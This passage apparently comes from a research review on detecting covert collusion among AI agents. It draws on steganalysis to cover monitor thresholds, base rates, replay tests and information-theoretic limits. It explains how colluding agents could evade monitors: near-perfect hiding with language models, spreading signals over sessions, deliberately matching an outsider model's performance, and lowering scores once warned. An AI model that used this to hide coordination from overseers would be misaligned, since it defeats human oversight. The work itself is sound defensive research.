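The best group of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores, so there is no need to try every combination. For example, if five agents score 3.1, 2.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the best pair is the two that score 3.1 and 2.7.

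| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top agent | 3.10 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| Top two | 2.90 | 0.23 | **2.9** |
| Top three | 2.07 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Top four | 1.60 | 0.10 | 1.3 |

The scan picks the top two. For eight agents, it needs 7 calculations to cover 254 possible groups. The operator sets one threshold from the highest S in each honest episode, which avoids the usual penalty for testing many groups separately.

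The scan identified exactly the right agents in almost every case when it used the strongest probe's scores. It did much worse with scores from a text classifier or the better of the two judges, where the average overlap between the suspects and the real colluders was 0.56 and 0.29 respectively (1 is a perfect match). But the scan depends on the scores, and on this benchmark high scores mostly show which agents received the brief, so the scan mostly finds those agents.

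When used to raise the alarm, the scan had a lower recall than taking the highest score (76% versus 86%). An operator could therefore use the highest score to raise the alarm and the scan to decide whose messages reviewers should read first.

### Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000

The next table shows the precision calculated from these recalls. The daily counts are for 100,000 episodes, 10 of them collusive, and the last column shows the same monitor in a riskier setting.

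| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongest probe | 1% | 86% | 8.6 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 46% |
| Strongest probe | 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 100 | 6.5% | 88% |
| Free-choice probe | 1% | 45% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 31% |
| Free-choice probe | 0.1% | 24% | 2.4 | 100 | 2.3% | 71% |
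| Mistral judge | 1% | 25% | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% |

The strongest probe is about as good as the hypothetical monitor in the worked example. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves about 900 reviews a day, but the probe then misses 1.6 more cases a day, or one for every 560 reviews saved. An operator that considers a miss as bad as 1,000 reviews should stay at 1%, despite the lower precision.

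The figures for a 0.1% false-alarm rate are rough because they depend on four false alarms in 3,894 honest episodes. The true rate could be from about 0.03% to 0.26%, which would put the strongest probe's precision between 3% and 20%. A precision of 50% would require a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, and establishing even a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000 honest episodes, nearly eight times as many as the benchmark has.

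All of this assumes that deployed agents resemble those in the benchmark. The thresholds often fail to maintain the intended false alarm rate on new tasks, and recall drops when colluders know about the monitor and try to evade it.

### Replaying messages to an outsider

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes detecting a private code by how the receiving agent reacts to a reworded message. If the original wording carries a code, rewording it should change what the intended partner does, but not what an uninvolved agent does.

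The test needs only the logged prompts and a way to run the partner's model again:

1. Take the prompt that the suspected partner received, including the other agent's message.
2. Reword the message but keep its meaning.
3. Sample the partner's replies to both versions and measure how much its actions change.
4. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that gets the same prompt without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
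5. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The size of a change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. Suppose the partner holds its price in 90% of replies to the original message and 20% of replies to the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it. The distance is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7. If the outsider's replies don't change, the gap is also 0.7. Denamganaï subtracts the change expected from random variation alone, so a gap can be slightly negative.

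Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers over ten hours. In the markets with a code, a message from one seller told its partner to hold its price if the message began with S, and to lower it if the message began with L. The table compares the gap with the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, which read all sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

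| Market | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated plans | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with stated plans that agree or conflict | 0.48 when they agree (0.32 to 0.64), 0.53 when they conflict (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

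The gap is large when there is a code and close to zero otherwise. The message reader flagged 35 of the 40 colluding markets and 9 of the 10 honest ones, so its verdict didn't help tell them apart. It flagged the fewest markets where the sellers used only the code, and it never named the colluding pair. A version that read only the first seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, so it caught no collusion, and its lack of false alarms is based on only ten honest markets.

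Ten markets per condition are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate for the replay test. Even if the test had raised no false alarms when applied to each of the ten honest markets separately, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% would take 299 honest markets without a false alarm. The published gaps are also averages over 40 replayed hours from ten markets, whereas an alarm would have to work on a single market with far fewer messages.

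The test misses any code that depends on meaning. A faithful rewording of "busy morning here" keeps the code, so the partner would react the same way and the gap would be zero. The sellers in the experiment also followed a scripted code and didn't expect the test.

The method also needs many samples. The later markets took 7,360 sampled replies for 160 replayed hours, or 46 for each replayed hour. That is too many for every message in 100,000 episodes, but it may be practical for episodes that another monitor has already flagged. It would also make a good second check, because it uses different evidence than a probe or a message reader. Two agents that legitimately share a private channel might trigger a false alarm from a probe, but there is no obvious reason for one to react to the exact wording of the other's messages. Harmless shorthand could be an exception, and Denamganaï leaves that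 to future work.

### What the false alarms are

Most of the strongest probe's false alarms come from agents that refused to collude. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate allows 19 false alarms. About 15 of them come from the 300 refusal episodes, a rate of about 5%, and about four come from the other 1,600 honest episodes, a rate of 0.25%.

Refusals make up 16% of the benchmark's honest episodes but are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. If the strongest probe kept its 0.25% false-alarm rate in deployment, its precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would be about 3.3% instead of 0.9%. That estimate could easily be too optimistic, because the same threshold flagged 28% of honest runs in which agents had received a neutral invitation to a private channel. If such runs made up 1% of traffic, they would more than double the false-alarm rate.

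The free-choice probe has the most trouble with honest coordination. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it detects private agreement more than intent to conceal. This is a serious weakness when agents are supposed to work together, since agreeing in private may be most of what they do.

The message reader in Denamganaï's markets flagged sellers who openly discussed price floors with their competitors, although nobody had told them to collude. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a proposal to fix prices counts as collusion whether or not anyone acts on it, so some of these nine "false" alarms might be correct. They would still be false alarms for covert collusion, because the sellers hid nothing. An operator that also wants to detect open price-fixing should count it separately. Otherwise, a monitor that catches only obvious cases will appear to be good at finding hidden ones.

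### Is an alarm about a refusal false?

An alarm on an agent that refuses an instruction to collude is false under the definition of covert collusion, because the agent hasn't coordinated with anyone toward an unapproved goal. Stopping the agent because of the alarm would punish it for behaving as its operator wants.

However, someone gave the agent the instruction it refused. If the instruction came from an attacker or another firm's agent, the operator would want to know, and the same instruction may have reached agents that accepted it. When a monitor is used to choose what to review, an alarm about a refusal should therefore count less against it than an alarm about an ordinary committee, and may even be useful. Such an alarm should still count as a full false alarm when the monitor is used to decide whether to stop the agents.

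Counting these alarms as true would mean changing the other figures too. If the monitor's job is to find instructions to collude, all 300 refusal episodes become positives, and the strongest probe catches about 875 of 1,300 positives. Its false-alarm rate improves to 0.25%, but its recall drops from 86% to 67% because it was trained to ignore agents that refused. The base rate would also have to include every episode in which an agent received such an instruction.

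In 154 episodes, agents had the brief but didn't act on it. Mohsin and Rahman count these as attempts, so the 59% that the probe flagged, about 91 episodes, count as successes. But it is hard to say that anyone coordinated if nobody made a deal or voted for the chosen option. Counting these episodes as honest would raise the false-alarm rate at the same threshold from 1% to 5.4% (110 of 2,054).

Reviewers can sort such alarms only if they can see the agents' private instructions and messages. In the benchmark's committees, a colluder's public argument can read like an independent technical opinion, and a refuser's may look much the same. An operator reviewing alarms about another firm's agents may never learn whether a flagged agent colluded or refused.

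## What has the search for hidden messages in images taught about rare targets?

Researchers in steganalysis look for hidden messages in digital images. They have the same problem as the operator of a collusion monitor, because nearly everything they examine is innocent. They call an unmodified image a cover and an image with a hidden message a stego image.

### A scan of three million images

In early 2001, US newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures posted online. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, tested the claim on more than two million images linked to eBay auctions.

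Their program, Stegdetect, looked for a side effect of hiding a message. A JPEG file stores an image as a list of whole numbers. The hiding programs of the time overwrote the last binary digit of many of these numbers, which can turn a 2 into a 3 or a 3 into a 2. Suppose an image has 600 twos and 400 threes. An encrypted message looks random, so writing it into all of those last digits leaves about 500 of each. Stegdetect tested whether pairs of neighbouring values, such as 2 and 3, occurred in suspiciously equal numbers.

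The first scan flagged about 17,000 images, or 0.85%. About 15,000 of those seemed to contain messages hidden with a program called JPHide. Provos and Honeyman used about 60 computers to try passwords from a dictionary on these 15,000. JPHide stores check data with each message, which shows whether a guess is correct. The computers found the passwords for images that Provos and Honeyman had planted as a test, but they found no genuine hidden message. A second scan, of a million images from Usenet discussion groups, flagged about 20,000 and again turned up no hidden message.

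Provos and Honeyman presented the work at a security conference in February 2002. They cited Axelsson's argument about the base-rate fallacy and judged that most of their alarms were probably false.

### What finding nothing can show

Provos and Honeyman considered three explanations: hardly anyone hides messages in online images, people use programs that Stegdetect can't detect, or they all choose strong passwords. They thought the first was the most likely, because if many people were hiding messages, some would surely use a detectable program and a weak password.

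How much the null result shows depends on the hiding program:

| Program | Stego images missed in tests | Could a password search confirm an alarm? |
|---|---:|---|
| JSteg | 2% | Yes, for the version with encryption |
| JPHide | 15% to 60% | Yes, if the password was weak |
| OutGuess 0.13b | 60% | No, too many wrong passwords seemed to fit |
| OutGuess 0.2 | All | No |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of JPHide messages. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were weak enough to guess. If that also held for JPHide users, the scan and the password search together would find between 10% and 21% of JPHide messages. Finding none in two million images would then put the rate below about 1 in 67,000 if recall was 10%, or 1 in 140,000 if it was 21%.

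That is good evidence against widespread use, but not against rare use. If two of the two million images had contained JPHide messages, the scan would have found nothing 62% to 81% of the time. Recall was zero for OutGuess 0.2, so the scan gives no upper limit on how widely that tool was used.

An operator that finds no collusion should likewise state a separate limit for each kind of collusion its monitor can detect. It will usually find alarms harder to settle than Provos and Honeyman did. They could check an alarm by guessing passwords, because a correct password produces the hidden message, which is close to proof. The operator can't check for a private code between two sellers this way, because such a code has no password.

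### One stego image in a thousand

In *Cover-aware Steganalysis*, Bunzel, Steinebach and Liu (2021) describe a police investigator who searches a suspect's computer for images with hidden messages. One image in 1,000 contains a message, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The investigator gets about 50 alarms from 1,000 images, and one of them is true.

They looked for better evidence instead of adjusting the threshold. The suspect may have kept the original photograph on the same drive. Software can find copies that look alike even if the files differ. The investigator picks the copy most likely to be the original, converts it to the suspicious image's size and compression quality, and compares the two.

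Under favourable conditions, this caught 97% of stego images without a false alarm. But the test set had only about 2,000 covers, so even if that result included all of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.15%. In less favourable conditions, the method they preferred wrongly flagged up to 6% of high-quality covers, which is no better than the detector in their example. Their accuracy figures also assume that half the images contain messages.

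That assumption is less strange than it looks, because the method only applies to pictures that exist in at least two versions. Having two versions is mildly suspicious in itself, so the search for copies raises the base rate before any detector runs. (People also keep resized copies of holiday photos, so the base rate may still be far below one half.)

For agents, the equivalent of the original photograph is a matching honest run, which shows what the same agents do on the same task when they can't communicate. Nakamura and colleagues' comparison with a non-collusive result and Denamganaï's comparison with an outsider both work this way. An honest run is a looser match than an original photograph because two honest runs of the same task can differ a lot.

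### Aiming for one false alarm in a million

In *Towards dependable steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker (2015) set a much stricter goal of a false-alarm rate of one in a million or less, known with high precision. They used photographs from Flickr, all with the same JPEG quality setting. They trained and validated on 449,395 covers and the same number of stego images. The test set had 4,062,128 covers and 407,417 stego images from 43,026 users.

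The standard detector combined the votes of 300 small classifiers, each using a random selection of an image's 22,510 measured features. It was excellent by the usual measures, missing 0.13% of stego images and wrongly flagging 0.9% of covers, but that 0.9% came to about 37,000 false alarms on the test set.

Standard training treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. The result depends mostly on typical images, while a very low false-alarm rate depends on the few covers (images without a hidden message) that look most like stego images (those with one). Pevný and Ker therefore trained to minimize the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches half of all stego images.

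A computer can't easily minimise that rate directly, because a tiny change in the classifier usually leaves the number of false alarms the same. The researchers replaced the count with a smooth penalty for each cover, based on how its score compares with the average stego score. With an exponential penalty, a cover that scores two points above that average gets a penalty of e², or about 7.4, while one that scores five points below gets less than 0.01. Training then concentrates on the highest-scoring covers. A squared penalty is less suitable because it also grows for covers that score far below the average, which are unlikely to cause false alarms.

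Because the exponential penalty concentrates on a few extreme covers, a single classifier trained with it overfitted its training images. On new images, its false-alarm rate was about four times that of the standard classifier. Combining 300 classifiers that each used only 100 features reduced the overfitting. Pevný and Ker also set every small classifier to the same false-alarm rate and chose how many votes would raise an alarm, instead of requiring a majority.

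The last column of the table gives the precision these detectors would have at the worked example's base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms on the test set | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training and thresholds | 99.9% | 1 in 110 | 37,000 | 1.1% |
| Standard training, new thresholds | 54% | 1 in 3,100 | 1,300 | 14% |
| Exponential penalty, new thresholds | 49% | 1 in 18,000 | 230 | 47% |

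Halving recall therefore raised precision more than fortyfold. But the best false-alarm rate was still about 55 times the goal of one in a million, and the messages were unusually easy to find because they were long. Pevný and Ker described what they had detected as "lousy, very high-bit rate, steganography". Their test set was also barely large enough to check whether a detector met the goal, since four million covers would produce only about four false alarms at that rate.

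Collusion monitors have had far less data. Mohsin and Rahman's larger set of honest episodes is about a thousandth the size of the Flickr test's set of cover images. Training for low false-alarm rates may still help, but Gao's attempt worked only at the looser of two false-alarm limits, perhaps because too few honest cases scored near the threshold for the stricter one.

### Thresholds from a formula

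A researcher can set a strict threshold without millions of examples, given a reliable formula for the distribution of innocent items' scores. *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, by Butora and Bas, gives such a formula for JPEG images saved at the highest quality setting.

Their detector builds on an attack that Butora had developed with Jessica Fridrich, whose group has produced much of the research on steganalysis. Opening a JPEG file produces fractional pixel values, which software rounds to whole numbers. In JPEGs of the highest quality without a hidden message, these rounding errors follow a known distribution. A hidden message makes them more variable. A neural network examines the errors in overlapping patches and averages the results into a score.

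Butora and Bas found that the scores of covers follow a normal distribution. Averaging over more patches makes the score steadier, so larger images have less variable scores. They prove a scaling law for this:

variance of the score = a + c / image size

The constants a and c come from covers of a few sizes. In an invented example with a = 0.1, c = 0.9 and size in megapixels, a 1-megapixel image has a variance of 1, and its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is 3.72 points above the mean. A 4-megapixel image has a variance of 0.325, so its threshold for the same rate is only 2.12 points above the mean.

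The law works only if the average score doesn't depend on image size. Neural networks usually add artificial pixels around an image's border, which affect small images more than large ones, so Butora and Bas turned this padding off. The actual false-alarm rates were then close to the predicted ones, even at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, their 40,000 test images should produce about four false alarms, which is too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000.

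The thresholds depend only on cover images, so they are valid whatever hiding method the sender uses. However, they require the compression software to stay the same and the images to be saved at the highest quality setting, which accounts for about 14% of Flickr uploads. Levecque, Klein and colleagues also work on JPEG images at this setting, because a forensic examiner needs an accurate false-alarm rate to make a decision.

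Nobody has a comparable formula for honest agents. Rounding errors come from fixed arithmetic, but an honest agent's messages depend on its model, task and instructions. Assuming a normal curve could set the threshold far too low, as in the earlier case of rare private coordination. An operator can, however, adjust the threshold for an episode's length. If the monitor averages scores over messages, long honest episodes will usually have steadier scores, so the threshold for long episodes can be lower. If it takes the highest score of any message, long episodes need a higher threshold.

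### When the images come from a different source

Provos and Honeyman had calibrated Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and got no false alarms. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate for such photographs was below 0.2%. On eBay, Stegdetect flagged 0.85% of images, more than four times that limit, and probably almost all were false alarms. Many internet images were low quality, and drawings and paintings with plain backgrounds made the test unreliable. *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect* (Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz, 2013) later tested the program on more than 65,000 images and also found generally high false-alarm rates, which depended on its sensitivity setting.

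A detector trained on images from one source usually makes more errors on images from another, a problem steganalysts call cover-source mismatch. According to an abstract by Fridrich and co-authors in the SPIE Digital Library, the size of the increase depends on both sources, the detector, the features it uses and the hiding method. The software that saves the file may also matter, and Benes, Hofer and Böhme studied the effect of using two versions of the same JPEG library. Butora and Bas note that mismatch harms the accuracy of neural networks more than that of older detectors, although neural networks are the most accurate on images like those they were trained on.

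Many innocent photographs carry an invisible watermark that identifies the owner. Adding one changes the image in much the same way as hiding a message, so these photographs can resemble stego images. Le, Graf and Franz (2013), in *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images*, found that a standard detector classified most images with one kind of watermark as stego images, which made it useless. A two-step detector recovered the original performance. A collusion monitor may likewise need a separate step to handle agents that legitimately coordinate in private.

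A partial remedy is to subtract each source's average from its measurements, so that the detector uses only how an image differs from others from the same source. Pevný co-wrote a study of Flickr images, listed in the SPIE Digital Library, in which simple corrections of this sort greatly reduced the loss from mismatch but didn't eliminate it. The study also covered detectors that can return "don't know". An operator monitoring AI agents could likewise subtract the average score for each model and task, and send episodes from unfamiliar models to a separate queue. But if most episodes with a particular model are collusive, subtracting their average hides the collusion.

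Mismatch is probably worse for agents than for images, because a collection of honest episodes becomes outdated whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions, while an old camera's photographs remain a fair sample of what that camera produces. The operator can at least stage new episodes, whereas a steganalyst who doesn't have the sender's camera can't take new photographs with it.

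Training examples are also cleaner for images, because a steganalyst can hide a message in a copy of a photograph and get two files that differ only because of the message. Researchers can't add collusion to a finished episode in the same way, so they usually instruct some agents to collude. The monitor may then learn to recognise the instruction, as happened with Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe.

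### Judging the sender instead of the image

A single image often contains too little evidence for a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000, as Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, argued in 2006. Suppose the police seize a computer with thousands of pictures. Testing each one will produce many alarms even if the owner is innocent. Ker proposed combining the scores of all the pictures to decide whether the owner had hidden anything at all, which he called pooled steganalysis. He compared three ways to do it:

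- Count how many images score above zero. Innocent images should do so about half the time.
- Average the scores.
- Estimate the share of images with a message and the length of the messages, then test how much better this explains the scores than assuming there are none.

Pooling a sender's images by averaging their scores can make hidden messages much easier to detect. Suppose innocent images' scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a hidden message adds 0.5 to an image's score. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that tests one image at a time catches about 0.01% of images with hidden messages. The average score of 100 innocent images has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations. If all 100 of a sender's images contain messages, the detector catches the sender 77% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

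If only ten of the 100 images contain messages, however, the average rises by just 0.05, and recall falls back to 0.01%. Extreme scores can also make averaging less effective. Ker found that the errors of real detectors sometimes vary so widely that their variance may be infinite. In one such case, averaging 100 images reduces the noise by a factor of less than five instead of ten. Counting positive scores avoids this problem, because each one adds one to the count, however large it is.

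Pooling makes cover-source mismatch more dangerous, because random errors cancel out over many images but a constant bias doesn't. If an honest person's camera adds 0.5 to every score, the rule that catches 77% of guilty senders will also flag this person 77% of the time. Likewise, pooling more episodes from an honest agent with an unusual writing style would make a false accusation more likely.

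In *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*, Steinebach, Liu and Ester (2019) applied pooling to a site the size of Instagram, with 95 million uploads a day. To keep false alarms to about one a day, they proposed acting against an account only after the detector had flagged several of its images.

However, their calculation greatly understates the false alarms. They multiply the false-alarm rate for one image by itself, which gives the chance that a few particular images are all wrongly flagged. But the rule applies to flags on any images in the account, so a false accusation becomes more likely as the number of images grows. One of their detectors wrongly flags about 31% of innocent images, so an honest account with 100 images would have about 31 flags, and almost every such account would exceed a threshold of five.

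The rule would have to require 42 flagged images to wrongly flag only about 1% of such accounts. An account with ten stego images would average about 38 and reach 42 only about one time in five. Another of their detectors is much better suited to pooling, because it wrongly flags only 0.39% of images and catches 93% of stego images if the messages nearly fill them. With that detector, a rule of five flagged images would wrongly flag about 1 in 20,000 honest accounts and catch nearly every account with ten stego images. This assumes that errors are independent within an account, but a single unusual camera could make them correlated.

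Another option is to compare senders with one another. Pevný and Ker did this in a test, described in the SPIE Digital Library, on up to 4,000 users with up to 200 images each. They looked for users whose images differed from those of the users most similar to them, and could detect a guilty user who sent messages of moderate length. The method needs no examples of images with hidden messages, but it assumes that most users are innocent. It could fail on something like the message board at OpenAI, where most of the active agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

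### A design for monitoring agents

In August 2026, Ghanem proposed applying steganalysis to groups of agents from different organisations. The proposal is only a design, and all the numbers in its results tables are placeholders, so it provides no evidence yet about how well such a monitor would work.

The monitor would use a classifier to combine five signals into a score: the dependence between messages and outcomes, the test that shuffles agents' identities, unusual wording for the context, the timing of messages and actions, and patterns in tool calls. Ghanem plans to test the monitor in a procurement auction, a group of reviewers and a code-review system, always on codes that were not in its training data. The colluders would typically need to send only one to three bits per round, for example to indicate who should win an auction.

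The threshold would be set on control episodes without collusion, at false-alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 episodes is collusive, most alarms would be false even at the stricter rate. The controls may also be too easy, because Ghanem describes them as episodes in which agents have no incentive to coordinate. They could therefore leave out legitimate coordination, much as a test set of images could leave out watermarked ones.

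The design does include a form of pooling. Colluders could spread a message over several sessions so that no single session contains enough evidence to detect it, so Ghanem suggests keeping a summary of each agent's behaviour, joining the summaries across sessions and testing the combined record. How far colluders could still reduce the evidence is a separate question.

Combining sessions requires knowing which ones belong to the same agent. A steganalyst can usually group images by account or computer. Agents are harder to group because one agent can use several names, as on the German-language wiki. An operator can get around changing names by assigning identifiers that agents can't change, but it still has to decide what counts as the same agent. If the operator replaces an agent's model, the old scores may no longer be comparable. If it wipes the memory but keeps the model, a code stored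 in the memory disappears, but a code learned in training may continue under a new identifier.

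## What changes when colluders adapt to the monitor?

Colluders who know about a monitor can make their episodes look more like honest ones, which lowers recall, and can collude more or less often, which changes the base rate. The calculations so far have held both recall and the base rate fixed.

### The most that messages can reveal

Even a perfect monitor can't catch colluders whose messages look exactly like honest ones. Cachin's bound formalizes this limit. It is based on a measure that the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 and that Ghanem applies to AI agents.

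Let x stand for everything the monitor reads in an episode. P(x) is the probability that honest agents produce x, and Q(x) is the probability that colluding agents do. The divergence between the two, also called relative entropy, is:

D = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

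A monitor reduces each x to one of two results, alarm or no alarm. Discarding detail can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the results for honest and colluding agents is at most D. Honest episodes raise an alarm with probability f and colluding ones with probability r, so:

f × ln(f / r) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f) / (1 − r)) ≤ D

With a divergence of 0.1 nats and a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall is at most about 13%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision is then at most 0.13%. Ghanem uses a simpler but looser bound, in which recall is at most f + √(D/2), where f is the false-alarm rate and D is the divergence. In the same case, that bound is 23%.

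| Divergence in nats | Highest recall at 1% false alarms | Highest recall at 0.01% false alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |

These are ceilings, and real monitors usually perform well below them. At 0.1 nats, the ceiling hardly drops when the false-alarm limit gets stricter, because the formula allows for colluders who behave exactly like honest agents in nine episodes out of ten and do something unmistakable in the tenth.

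At zero divergence, collusive and honest episodes look the same to the monitor, so recall equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold and the ROC curve is the diagonal. An alarm then carries no information, so precision equals the base rate whatever the threshold. If 1 in 10,000 episodes is collusive, the operator should check every episode if a miss is worse than 9,999 false alarms, and none otherwise.

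To reach zero divergence, a sender must know exactly how likely an honest sender is to produce each message. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, considers this unlikely in practice. It is more plausible for a language model, which computes a probability for every word it might write next. Denamganaï cites several schemes that make secure hiding practical with such models.

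The bound applies only to what the monitor reads. If two sellers' messages look perfectly honest but their prices still follow the messages, the divergence is larger for a monitor that reads both messages and prices than for one that reads only messages. The divergence shrinks when the monitor sees less. Ghanem shows that if messages are independent, seeing a quarter of them leaves at most a quarter of the divergence, which would lower the ceiling in the worked case from 13% to 5%.

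### Why longer monitoring helps

Any divergence above zero between honest and colluding sellers' messages adds up as they send more of them. Suppose honest sellers write "busy morning here" on half of all days and "slow morning here" on the other half, while colluding sellers write "busy" on 60% of days. Each message has a divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the messages are independent, their divergences add, so 50 messages total about 1 nat.

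The table compares the ceiling with the recall of a simple monitor that counts how often a seller writes "busy", at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Messages | Total divergence in nats | Highest possible recall | Recall from counting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.2 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 66% | 16% |
| 200 | 4.1 | 98% | 69% |
| 400 | 8.2 | Over 99% | 95% |

Colluders who are monitored for longer therefore have to send less hidden information per message to stay equally hard to detect. If the share of "busy" messages is a small amount δ above one half, each message adds about 2δ² nats of evidence, and n messages add about 2nδ². To hold that total constant, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The number of messages that differ from what an honest seller would have written, nδ, then grows only in proportion to √n, so sellers who send 100 times as many messages can alter only ten times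 as many.

Ker conjectured the square-root law of steganography in 2006. In Vlasov's version, someone hides M bits across N similar objects, and a monitor pools the evidence from all of them. As N grows, the monitor eventually becomes almost perfect if M grows faster than √N, and eventually does no better than guessing if M grows more slowly.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested this law on images with three hiding methods and four detection methods and found close agreement. Vlasov repeated the test with newer methods on two collections of roughly 10,000 photographs each, cropped to different sizes. Hidden messages of a fixed length were harder to detect in larger images, but messages whose length grew in proportion to the number of pixels, N, were easier to detect. Detectability stayed about constant when message length grew with √N, and was slightly steadier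 when it grew with √N × log N.

The law doesn't apply to perfect hiding, because zero divergence remains zero over any number of messages, so the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic. The proof that Vlasov cites assumes that the objects are alike and independent, which an agent's successive messages are not. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes the same law for covert radio, where the sender and receiver usually need to share a secret beforehand, and notes that the law may not hold for every kind of channel. Nobody seems to have tested the law on groups of AI agents.

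The law mainly gives operators a reason to keep long records. Two sellers who need to exchange a signal every day can't keep reducing it, so if they hide it imperfectly, a monitor can eventually detect them, but only by combining their sessions, as in pooled steganalysis. The collusion may already have caused harm by then.

### Measuring hidden information by its use

Cachin's measure requires knowing what honest messages look like, and it can't detect perfectly hidden messages. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether a message helps its intended receiver more than it helps an outsider. The outsider, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

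Both models do the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is:

gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it)

Suppose the task is to predict whether a seller will raise its price tomorrow. The message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 54%. The gains are 40 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is 36 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.9, so the sentinel cannot access 90% of the message's value to the receiver.

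In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. Reading its own notes improved one model's accuracy by 52 points. A sentinel that had learned half of the model's codewords gained 37 points, so the normalised gap was 0.29. A sentinel that had learned none gained very little, and the gap was 0.92. When the sentinel was a copy of the model, the gap was about zero.

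The gap also distinguishes a private code from an open one. Another model, which summarised loan applications, learned to write more negatively about one nationality. An ordinary model could use that tone just as well to predict the loan decision, so the gap was not positive.

Because the gap depends on usefulness, even a single hidden bit can produce a large gap. Measuring it can therefore help detect short messages, which are the hardest to detect under the square-root law. A monitor can use the same asymmetry with two separate agents by replaying a message to a suspected partner and an outsider. As Denamganaï notes, Anwar and colleagues tested the gap only on models communicating with themselves.

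False alarms can occur here too. A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap without a hidden code, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing sentinels of different abilities. An honest partner may also understand a message better than the sentinel because it remembers earlier work. The operator would therefore need to set a threshold using honest runs, as with any other score.

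The gap can also miss collusion, because the auditor has to choose a task on which the hidden information matters, and the information has to affect the receiver's behaviour during the test. A receiver could deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because ignoring the message entirely would look suspicious, so the receiver has to match the sentinel's performance. The operator can make that harder by using several sentinels or keeping their identity secret.

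### Agents that know about the monitor

To test the effect of a warning alone, Mohsin and Rahman told every agent that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state, but left the probe and its threshold unchanged. Recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to try to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time.

Most of the loss occurred because all agents' scores shifted down, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Mohsin and Rahman report a similar result from Aritra Das and colleagues (2026), who warned colluders that a probe was monitoring them. At a fixed threshold the probe caught fewer of them, but its AUROC barely changed.

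Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged. In a simple model, honest and colluding scores follow normal curves of equal width, spaced so that recall is 87% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Lowering all scores until recall matches the other two results shows how large the effect on a fixed threshold can be.

| Condition | Drop in all scores, in standard deviations | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
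|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No warning | 0 | 87% | 1% | 0.993 | 0.9% |
| Warning | 0.57 | 71% | 0.19% | 0.993 | 3.7% |
| Warning and instruction to evade | 1.0 | 55% | 0.04% | 0.993 | 11% |

Only the recall figures come from the experiment. In the model, precision rises to 11% while the monitor misses nearly half the collusion. An operator that tracked only AUROC and precision would think the monitor had improved. The clearest warning sign is the number of alarms, which would fall from about 1,000 a day to about 50. The betting test for changed traffic described earlier wouldn't detect this change, because it responds only to rising scores. The operator needs a second test for falling scores.

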